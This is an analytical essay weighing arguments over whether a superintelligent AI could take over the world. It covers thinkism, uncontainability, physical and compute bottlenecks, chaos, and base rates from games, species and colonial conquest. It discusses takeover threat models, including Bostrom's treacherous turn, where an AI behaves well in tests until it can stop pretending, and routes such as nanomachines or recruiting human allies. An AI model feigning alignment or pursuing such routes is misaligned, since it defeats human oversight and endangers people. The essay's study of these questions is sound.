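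Hoel draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm that beats its rivals on some problems must do worse on others. For example, any rule for guessing the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s is right exactly half the time, averaged over every possible string. But the real world doesn't produce every string equally often. Where patterns tend to persist, a rule that learns from the past will usually beat one that ignores it. Hoel recognises this difficulty and relies on the looser principle that getting better at one thing generally means getting worse at another.

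One of Hoel's readers replied to both his argument and Kelly's. The reader argued that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorems imply, and may be far from the point where any further improvement at some problems means getting worse at others. Speed is also limited, by the speed of light, but many machines are far faster than people. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems now do very well at several tasks, and he expects AI as general as a human mind in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. His argument works best against a machine that would be perfect at everything, but a takeover would require only an AI much better than people at whatever determines who controls the world.

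Kelly also makes an argument that does not depend on any limit to intelligence. He rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that even the cleverest person could not work out how the human body ages by reading all the existing papers, because much of the necessary data does not exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out, and scientists still have to check it against real cells, which would grow no faster than before. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up research significantly, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence*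 is also Cegłowski's main target. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of one chapter of the book, Davis criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

The word "magic" fits best when someone expects an AI to win simply because it is intelligent, and never asks how its decisions would turn into events in laboratories and factories. That expectation involves a leap similar to one Schradle describes, reporting that the anthropologist James Frazer thought magicians believed that things act on one another at a distance "through a secret sympathy". But someone can decline to name the steps and still accept that there must be some, and that each would take time and materials.

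### From ability to an unknown method

Defenders can reply that their argument runs in the opposite direction to god-of-the-gaps reasoning. That reasoning infers an agent from an unexplained event, while they start with evidence of an agent's ability and infer that it would succeed, even if by an unknown method. A shopkeeper uses god-of-the-gaps reasoning if he finds his till empty behind a locked door, cannot explain it, and concludes that a ghost took the money. But if the police warn him that a gang plans to rob him and has already robbed forty shops with the same lock, he should expect to lose the money even if he has no idea how the gang gets in. His expectation rests on the gang's record, not on his ignorance of the method, and that ignorance gives him no reason to feel safe.

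The reply is correct about the form of the argument. But the gang exists and has robbed forty shops, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. If a defender's only support for the AI's ability is that nobody knows the limits of intelligence, he is again treating a gap in our knowledge as evidence.

There is also a limit to how far a defender can appeal to ignorance. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared Bostrom with sceptical theists, religious philosophers who answer the argument that pointless suffering is evidence against God by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom warns that an AI that behaves well in every test may be waiting until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which he calls a treacherous turn. Both tell people to distrust what looks like good evidence because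 a far superior mind is involved. Danaher, who has some sympathy with Bostrom, thought the comparison could show either that the suspicion is absurd, since it would apply even to the self-driving cars of the time, or that it is justified and people should shut down AI research altogether.

Danaher is concerned with an AI's motives rather than how it would win, but he mentions a criticism of sceptical theism that applies to both. If people can't tell what God would do, they must also give up every argument for God that depends on knowing what he would do. Similarly, a defender who insists that a superintelligence would think in ways no human can conceive can't justifiably be sure what it would achieve. The novice facing Stockfish avoids this problem because he knows a lot about the program's results, even if he knows little about its next move.

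### Magic in the technical sense

Yudkowsky himself uses the word "magic", but in a technical sense. A strategy is magic to a group of people if they could not understand why it works even after seeing the whole plan. His example is showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century.

*Strong uncontainability*, a page from Arbital, a website that explained many of Yudkowsky's ideas, works through the example with a reader from the tenth century. If asked how to cool a house, he might suggest building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. The reader may be as clever as any modern engineer, but he would not expect cold air to come out even if he had an exact blueprint, because he doesn't know how pressure affects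 temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee the options it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its standard example. As with Stockfish, people could not foresee its moves, but anyone who knows the rules can verify a checkmate. Chess therefore doesn't illustrate what Arbital calls "strong" uncontainability, where people would not recognise the agent's strategies as good even if they saw them in advance, as in the air conditioner example. Arbital also notes that an AI can surprise people while being less competent than they are, because it may search among options that people find hard to think about, so unpredictability alone is no reason to expect an AI to win.

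Something can look like magic without breaking any law of nature. The blogger Expertium, in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, agrees that no intelligence can override physics, but points out that human skill is often enough to look like magic. For example, Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies places from photographs, correctly guessed that a picture of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. One such guess might be luck, or one success picked from hundreds of attempts. But if he could do it regularly, viewers would be wise to bet on him even if they had no idea what he had noticed.

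Cegłowski gives an example that seems to count against such strategies. He says that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into its carrier. But Hawking could have asked somebody to mix a sedative into the cat's food, and the cat would not have understood the plan even while eating the food.

People can easily overrate the air conditioner example as evidence because they already know that air conditioners work. If the medieval reader also received plans for a perpetual motion machine, he would be just as puzzled by them, and he could not tell from his puzzlement which machine would run. He would do better to ask what else the two designers had built. A good design also isn't enough to build the machine. Cegłowski remarks that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to start making microchips on a desert island, and an engineer sent back to the tenth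 century would have similar trouble getting a compressor.

Yudkowsky thinks people should expect to meet magic mainly in complicated fields they understand poorly, above all the human mind. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that minds respond to some inputs in ways nobody would have guessed. In fields people understand well, he and his allies accept limits that an all-powerful god would not have. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example that no mind, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. It also uses the absence of visible aliens as weak evidence that nobody will discover a way to travel faster than light.

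Gold also shows that a limit on one method may not apply to others. Chemical reactions cannot turn other metals into gold, but an alchemist who concluded from this that nobody would ever make gold would have been wrong. As Cegłowski notes, physicists learned to do it with nuclear reactions, which would have sounded mystical to Newton, who was an alchemist as well as a physicist. Cegłowski tells the story to show how little anyone understands about minds, but it also helps his opponents' case.

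### When to predict success without a mechanism

These examples suggest three conditions under which it is reasonable to expect an agent to succeed by a method that nobody can name.

1. The agent has a record of success at this kind of task that luck and selective reporting cannot explain.
2. The task allows many methods that the person making the prediction has not examined.
3. No known limit blocks every method.

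Without the record, we have no positive evidence that this agent is good at finding methods. If there are only a few possible methods, someone who has checked them all and found that none works should conclude that the agent will fail. And if some limit blocks every method, the agent will fail however capable it is.

| Case | Record of success | Many unexamined methods | No limit blocks them all | Expect success? |
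|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine playing a human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect player trying to win at noughts and crosses against someone competent | No, only draws | No | No | No |
| A professional hired to break into an office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A "system" for choosing lottery numbers | No | Yes | No | No |
| A faith healer | No | Yes | Yes, for many illnesses | No |

The chess engine meets the conditions only if it has enough pieces. If Stockfish had only a king against a king and queen, it would be just as skilful, but a lone king cannot give checkmate, so nobody should expect it to win.

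Anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw at noughts and crosses. Arbital imagines a program getting around this by turning some of its transistors into a radio, reaching the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is partly a joke, but a machine playing a game could indeed do things besides make the moves the game allows.

Suppose the professional has got into 19 of the 20 offices he has tried. Laplace, who dealt with Newton's planets, also devised a rule for such cases. For someone with no prior opinion about the professional's success rate, the chance of success next time is

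(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) = 20/22, or about 91 percent.

The owner of the next office can use this figure without knowing whether the man will pick a lock, copy a pass or follow a delivery driver through the door. But in using it, he assumes that his office is like the other twenty. If they were dentists' surgeries and his is a bank vault, he can learn very little from the figure.

The lottery system fails because, in a fair draw of six numbers from 49, every ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching all six, however the buyer chose the numbers. The seller may be able to point to a past winner, but with millions of people playing, somebody was likely to win. This limit applies only to ways of choosing numbers, so it wouldn't stop someone who bribed the people running the draw.

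The case against the faith healer rests only on his record. Doctors do not fully understand the body, and no law of nature prevents a sick person from recovering. But if half the people with some complaint get better on their own, 500 recoveries among 1,000 visitors are no evidence that he can heal, and his advertisements will leave out the 500 who did not recover. If his supporters cited gaps in medical knowledge instead of his record, they would be making a god-of-the-gaps argument.

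Few people deny that the world contains many methods nobody has examined, so the main dispute about superintelligence is over its track record. Because no superintelligence exists, it has no successes or failures to cite. Defenders of the takeover argument have to rely instead on the records of AI in narrower fields, humans competing with other animals, or modern societies compared with medieval ones. A critic may reasonably doubt that these records apply to superintelligence.

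Critics also dispute whether limits would prevent a takeover. Known physics rules out some routes to one, but nobody has found a law that rules out all of them. Kelly's argument about experiments suggests a weaker limit. If every route took years of testing and building, people might have time to notice and respond, even if no route was impossible.

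## Physical and practical bottlenecks as tests of the claim

A bottleneck is a limit that extra intelligence might not remove, such as the time experiments take, the supply of energy and factories, or missing data. A critic can name ten bottlenecks and hear each time that a smarter mind would find a way around it, while the defender stays as confident as before. Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about the motive claim. They object that whenever new evidence seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two reply that their theory allowed for it all along.

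### An argument about tiny machines

One long exchange of this kind concerns nanotechnology. Yudkowsky has often used self-copying, bacteria-sized machines made of diamond-like material to illustrate how a superintelligence might win. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous physicist titotal, who simulates matter at that scale, looked into the research behind the idea.

In the early 2000s a small group of scientists set out to build a factory that would assemble objects molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Their first task was to use a tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, then withdraw the tool without pulling the atoms off. In one simulation a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. The tools also tended to fuse when they met. In a later simulation the germanium tip succeeded every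 time, which titotal found hard to believe. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because it is extremely hard to image the surface clearly enough to see whether the atoms are in place.

At the pace of research in 2023, titotal guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010. An AI would speed the work up, but titotal expected it to lose time waiting for parts, samples and repairs. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another forum essay, argues that the chemistry itself is difficult because controlling single atoms takes something very like an enzyme, the kind of large molecule that living cells already use.

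Defenders replied in the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that titotal had described what people find hard, which is little evidence of what a superintelligence would find hard. Some added that the argument for takeover never depended on these machines. One critic compared this to Alice warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She could still be right, but her listeners should now trust her a little less. A defender answered that the real theory was that a brilliant saboteur was on board, that the boilers were only an example of what he might do, and that the chance of sinking was 56.4 percent both before and after hearing from the engineer.

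Suppose the saboteur has ten known methods, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working, and there is a 50 percent chance that some unknown method would work. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^10, or about 83 percent. If the engineer rules out one known method, the chance falls to about 81 percent, so the defender was nearly right to ignore the news about the boilers. But if the engineer rules out all ten, it falls to 50 percent, and someone who still says 83 percent has made a mistake. Even 50 percent is probably too high, because the ten methods were the best anyone could think of, and their failure is a reason to doubt the unknown ones too.

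The reply "A smarter mind would find a way round" is therefore fair under the same conditions as any other prediction that someone will succeed by an unnamed method, so it does not answer an obstacle that blocks every route. A defender in the same discussion accepted this, saying that physical arguments can rule out some actions for any superintelligence and that nobody needs to worry about an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth.

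### Which obstacles block every route

| Obstacle | Example | What it blocks | Effect on the claim that an AI would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of physics and computation | Nothing travels faster than light | Every route that needs the impossible step | Refutes it if all routes need that step |
| Limits of prediction | Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead | Plans that need a long, exact forecast | Removes some routes |
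| Time for experiments | A trial must follow patients for years | No route permanently | Delays a win |
| Materials and factories | Chip plants take years to build | No route permanently | Makes a win slower, dearer and easier to notice |
| Human opposition | People cut the power | Whatever people notice in time and can stop | Depends on what people do |

Only limits of physics and computation count directly against an outcome-level claim, and it is easy to overestimate what they rule out. One participant in the nanotechnology discussion tried to show that sunlight could not power a rapid spread of diamond machines. He assumed that the air holds 10^20 moles of carbon dioxide, that turning each mole into diamond takes 390 kilojoules, and that the Earth receives 10^17 watts from the Sun. He concluded that converting even 1 percent of the atmosphere would take thousands of years, but his own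 figures give about 12 years for all the carbon dioxide. He also overestimated the amount of the gas more than a thousandfold, and with the right amount the answer is under four days. No machine could use all that sunlight, but the time is short enough that energy alone doesn't rule the machines out. His objection was still the right kind, because anyone can check the numbers and a real shortage of energy would limit a mind of any intelligence.

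The other obstacles matter most together. Suppose people have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a hostile project and stopping it. A project that takes a month has a 98 percent chance of finishing, and one that takes ten years has an 11 percent chance. So evidence of long delays counts heavily against a scenario in which everyone dies without warning. It counts less against a gradual takeover in which people see what the AI is doing and welcome it because it is useful.

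### The pinball table

A pinball player, however clever, can lose track of the ball after a few bounces. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) worked out why in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He imagined a flat, frictionless table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle, where the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

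Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is L. Suppose the ball is off course sideways by a tiny distance d when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball strikes a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by twice as much, at least 2d/R. It then travels at least L to the next disk, and the error grows on the way:

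new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error

In the AI Impacts example, R is 2 centimetres and L is 5 centimetres, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to about 5 millimetres after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disk could miss it.

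Better aim helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict its path by the fourth bounce. Improving his aim a millionfold, to the width of an atom, lets him predict only eight more bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe this as a logarithmic return, meaning that predicting each additional bounce requires multiplying the precision again.

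Heninger says quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, which is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, a rough calculation from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle puts the limit at about 22 bounces, though the thermal motion of atoms would spoil the aim sooner. There is still a limit that more thinking doesn't raise.

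Systems that magnify small errors in this way are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories in which an AI slightly changes a listener's tone of voice by saying something, and so starts a chain of events that ends in its victory. No mind could plan such a chain. The page also argues that perfect manipulation of people is less likely than some fear, because parts of the brain can behave chaotically, and even the best possible copy of such a part would stop matching the original within about a second. It concedes that few people's worries depend on such stories.

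One good reply to the pinball argument is that a person can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting what it will do next. A casino can roughly predict this year's earnings without knowing where the roulette ball will land. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple systems, but add that the statistics of some complicated systems also change unpredictably.

Another reply is that an agent can make up for poor forecasts by making fast corrections as it goes. A participant in the forum discussion of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* pointed out that anyone could guide the ball between the disks by hand. Another gave the example of fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems hold extremely chaotic hot gas in place.

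An agent can also choose a less chaotic route. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where they know what it will do. A participant quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. So a player may score highly even when the ball's path is hard to predict. Someone who cared only about the score could also tamper with the machine.

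*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that people cannot plan either. It argues that a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That would be hard to show, but a defender who assumes that plenty is left to find has not shown that either. An AI that wants to steer a chaotic system also needs sensors and machines in the right places, or people willing to act for it.

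### Waiting for experiments, computers and data

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster, and they do not claim that thinking can replace every experiment. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, making it only 2.5 times faster, and even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

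They then list ways a fast thinker could wait less. It could find the answer in old data, replace one slow test with many quick ones, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They cite general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 eclipse. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion, but which finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

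This is a much better answer than "it would find a way", because a critic can take a real project and estimate how much time each method would save. The examples are weaker. Einstein's theory is one of science's greatest successes, and a fair test would also count theories that fitted old data well and then failed. The genome project saved about 13 percent of its planned time, although the team did most of the mapping in the last two years with better equipment.

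In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. He notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. If he is right, superintelligence will take longer to arrive, but that is little evidence about who would win once it did.

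Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts numbers on one such limit. AI researchers need computing power, or compute, to run experiments, and the question is how much faster AI software could improve if the number of AI researchers grew without limit while the amount of compute stayed the same. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

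speed = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however large L becomes.

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, because the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones, and because more efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A forum commenter on the piece added that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments had varied by a factor of about 100 million,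 and the labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If ρ had been −0.4 all along, compute would have been so scarce at the start that extra researchers would have been nearly useless, which is hard to believe.

Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI systems could, within a year and without new hardware, achieve software improvements equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in compute. This is far more useful than saying that a superintelligence would find a way around a compute shortage. If a critic measured ρ, which describes how well research labour can substitute for compute, and got −0.4, that would show that software progress could never run more than about six times faster than it does now.

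Data may be a tighter limit than compute. Transformer's 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out the disagreement. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to develop a way of learning as efficient as a person's, which would let them master new fields from a few real examples. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than self-driving cars have needed. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that efficient learning cannot help where the data does not exist. Much of what chip engineers know, for instance, is not written down. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*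 argues that simulations cannot fill the gap, partly because an AI cannot judge success at tasks it does not yet understand.

Transformer points out that the two sides disagree mostly about when AI will transform the world, not whether it will. Davidson's side expects the change to begin within months of AI taking over its own research, while Reed's side thinks it could take five or twenty years, or longer. The extra years would give people more time to find faults and prepare defences, which could change who wins.

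### Positions with no winning move

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel supposes for the sake of argument that an AI is a hundred times smarter than a human at everything people do. He says he would not be worried even if someone built it tomorrow. He says he could beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns, though he is not a practised player. He thinks a great human player with a 30-second head start would usually beat it at the computer strategy game StarCraft. He argues that people overrate intelligence because they usually compare players who start out equal.

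Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat all the nations on Earth. He compares the AI's position to starting StarCraft with one drone on a map the opponent's bases already cover. He also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it cannot even predict next week's weather.

The question about the weather is easy to answer. As one of Hoel's readers pointed out, an agent does not need a forecast if its plan works in any weather. But Hoel is right that some positions are lost at any level of intelligence, so anyone who says that an AI would win has to say what it would start with. The same is true of Hoel, whose conclusion depends on the single drone. An AI might begin with millions of copies of itself, money, access to company computers, and many people who rely on it. Another reader thought humanity was more likely to simply hand over control.

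The pinball discussion includes a similar exchange about the board game Go. A participant argued that even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average person who began with enough extra stones. Someone replied that the people who are not worried about AI are giving it as many stones as they can. People can then investigate Hoel's argument by finding out how much of the economy and the armed forces AI systems can run without human help.

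Intelligence may bring less power than defenders expect, even from a good starting position. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge that other people accumulated and shared, and to the systems that let him trade with strangers. An AI twice as clever as any person would not automatically have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century.

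Katja Grace adds that cleverer people do not dominate society. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, legal rights and trust also bring power, and people could refuse to give these to an AI.

These comparisons are evidence against takeover by an AI slightly better than the best human, but weaker evidence against takeover by one better than humanity together. Grace allows for this, and thinks AI systems would probably absorb information and coordinate better than people do. She says that AIs only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over, while AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She argues that the outcome depends on how much mental work AI systems can do in total, how much of it they direct at gaining power, and how long people have to adapt while the amount is still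 small. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

For each objection, Grace describes what the world might look like if she were right. For example, if people are already near the limit of what intelligence can do in many fields, she expects a short golden age of science. After that, progress would be very fast only in fields where thinking had been the main constraint, and she does not expect medicine to be one of them.

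### Saying in advance which limits would count

Defenders should also say which limits would lower their estimates, and by how much. If they would answer "it would find a way round" to every possible obstacle, then no obstacle could count as evidence against their claim. One participant in the nanotechnology discussion came close to giving such an estimate. He imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories, a billion years to think and almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of designing the machines. He expected a superintelligence to be more capable still, but his figure leaves about a 60 percent chance that even that much thought would not be enough.

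Naming such limits can also expose a starting estimate that is too high. Suppose a defender gives an AI a 90 percent chance of winning. He admits a 20 percent chance that every route would turn out to need at least five years of visible construction, and says that his estimate would then fall to 50 percent. His estimates for the two cases have to average out to 90 percent:

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × x = 90%

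The solution is x = 100%, so he would have to be certain that the AI would win if a faster route exists. If he would put the chance at only 95% in that case, his estimate today should be 86%.

Critics can make their position unfalsifiable too, by answering every proposed way around an obstacle with a new obstacle. A critic who thinks the need for experiments will always hold an AI back should name a result that would surprise them, such as an AI designing a complicated machine that works the first time anyone builds it, and say how much that result would raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover.

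## Base rates: what past gaps in ability can show

When asked how an AI would take over, some defenders of the takeover claim reply that the claim rests on how often the more capable side has won in the past, and that anyone can check this frequency. They are reasoning like a bookmaker, who can take bets on a boxing match without knowing which punch will end it because he knows how often strong favourites win.

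The reference class is the set of past cases being counted, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the more capable side won.

1. Choose a reference class, such as wars between unequal powers.
2. Count how often the more capable side won.
3. Adjust the figure for the ways in which the new case differs from the old ones.
4. Apply the result to a contest between people and a superintelligence.

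The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applies this method to AI at length in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

Anyone who counts how often the more capable side won has to define "more capable" without referring to who won. The writer Magnus Vinding complains that people who discuss AI switch between two meanings of intelligence: thinking ability and the general ability to achieve goals. He points out that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. If a defender of the takeover argument means the ability to achieve goals, he comes close to defining the more capable side as whichever one wins, and a count would test nothing. If he means thinking ability, he can learn something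 from a count, but he also has to check that thinking ability decided the contests.

### Games

Games have the clearest record, because anyone can compare the scores that Elo ratings predict with actual results. A novice who expects to lose to Stockfish is relying on a very good base rate. Both players in chess also start with the same pieces, so there is little doubt that ability decides the game.

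The forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* examines how superhuman chess programs have played. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than a day and beat Stockfish, losing only 24 of 1,200 games. But it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries rather than finding a secret shortcut to victory, and experts could see the point of most of its moves. Accuracy in human world championships did not jump after computers overtook people. The essay concludes that a superintelligence asked to run a paperclip factory would mostly give familiar advice and carry it out better.

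This is some evidence against expecting strategies that people could not understand even if they saw them. It is not evidence that people would win, because AlphaZero would beat any human with familiar moves. Readers of the essay also replied that Go looks different. One suggested ordering noughts and crosses, chess and Go by how many strategies each allows, and extrapolating the trend to the real world, which allows far more.

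The essay also estimates that a grandmaster would beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. It rates AlphaZero at 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 points, so losing a queen, worth nine or ten pawns, would leave AlphaZero at about 1500, a thousand points below a grandmaster. This figure is calculated rather than taken from a match, and it assumes that a pawn is worth the same number of points to every player. Still, the general point is sound, and it resembles Hoel's about playing a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns. A base rate from level games with fixed rules doesn't apply to a contest that starts unequal and in which people could switch off the machine halfway through.

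### Humans and other species

The arrival of a more intelligent species was often a disaster for large animals. Freitas-Groff uses an estimate that half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after humans reached them. The losses occurred on most continents, though scientists still dispute how much a changing climate contributed. If hunters caused the mammoth's extinction, they did so by pursuing food, not because they wanted to exterminate it, so this class also suggests that a stronger party can destroy a weaker one without hostility.

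But intelligence has not usually had this effect. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled what happened to them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point about elephants, which do not rule over gnats. Freitas-Groff allows for this by averaging across related species. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so he divides the 50 percent figure for humans by eight to get 6.25 percent. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent.

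All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in which species count as similar to an AI. The lower figures are right if the gap in ability between a superintelligence and people would be roughly like the gap between a gorilla and a monkey. If it would be more like the gap between human hunters and mammoths, including gorillas in the average understates the danger.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, denies that any future lead could resemble the one people have over chimpanzees. He argues that humans made two advances that can happen only once. They acquired symbolic language, which lets them build up abstract knowledge, and they began to improve on the tools their ancestors had made. Science could become more accurate, but people can already predict the motion of the planets, so they cannot repeat the leap from having no physics to having some. Vinding therefore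 thinks that people would understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who notes that physics already lets people calculate limits on a computer the size of the solar system.

Like Grace, Vinding attributes to accumulated culture most of what defenders attribute to intelligence. He adds that most of the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees opened long after the human brain evolved.

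Vinding is persuasive about culture, but the extinctions don't fit his argument well. The hunters had language and stone weapons but no writing or science, so a lead much smaller than the modern one was apparently enough. It also doesn't follow that no other step of the same importance remains, since no animal without language could have described what language would bring. And an AI wouldn't have to build a culture from nothing, because it could read what people have written. Vinding's argument is stronger when applied to the losing side, because people could work out what was happening to their species and tell each other how to respond, which mammoths could not do.

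### Encounters between human societies

Contests between human societies avoid that difficulty, because both sides can plan. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), reports that Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914. The most famous case is the Aztec empire, which Hernán Cortés conquered with about 500 Spaniards, according to popular accounts.

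That account is a myth. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans helped the Spanish as warriors, guides and translators, according to a 2021 Oxford University Press article that cites the historian Matthew Restall. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox is also said to have killed thousands in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and badly weakened its army before the city fell in 1521.

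Hoffman replies that disease alone cannot explain European success. In an interview with History News Network, he points out that Europeans colonised India even though people there had the same immunity as they did. He doesn't credit industry either, because Europeans already controlled 35 percent of the globe before they industrialised. He thinks their lead in guns and armed ships was critical.

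None of these explanations requires the Spaniards to have been cleverer than the Aztecs. The conquest is better evidence that a small force with superior weapons can win when its opponents are divided and it can recruit some of them. A defender of takeover arguments might cite this, since an AI could also look for human allies. But the Tlaxcaltecs, who fought alongside Cortés, had their own reasons to oppose the Aztecs, and without allies like them he would have had only his 500 men.

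Hoffman also notes that the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians were far more advanced than Europeans for centuries, yet none established global dominance. Some may have been unable to, and others may not have tried. Counting only conquests leaves out societies that had the means to conquer but no wish to, so we can't learn anything about motive from it. Hoffman's 84 percent is a share of the world's land, not the share of encounters that Europeans won. Calculating that second share would require a list that includes failed expeditions.

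*How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft, compiles such a list for wars. It covers 200 conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, after allowing for the stronger side's commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of them, but its share fell from 88.2 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 48.8 percent in the second half of the twentieth.

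This is a real base rate, but for material strength rather than intelligence. Arreguin-Toft calculated strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. By that measure, humanity would be much the stronger side when a superintelligence first appeared, so the 71.5 percent would be humanity's chance of winning. Arreguin-Toft's explanation of the upsets still gives some support to takeover arguments. He argues that the strategies the two sides choose matter more than their resources, and if so, a better strategist could overcome a large material disadvantage. But a great power that loses a distant war can often go home, so many of these defeats are weak evidence about a fight in which the losers would have nowhere to go.

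### Rival classes

Critics have their own reference classes, including new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, and apocalyptic forecasts, all of which have so far failed. Grace mentions the "population bomb". In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but famine on that scale did not come. She recalls such worries as compelling abstract arguments that turned out not to fit the world.

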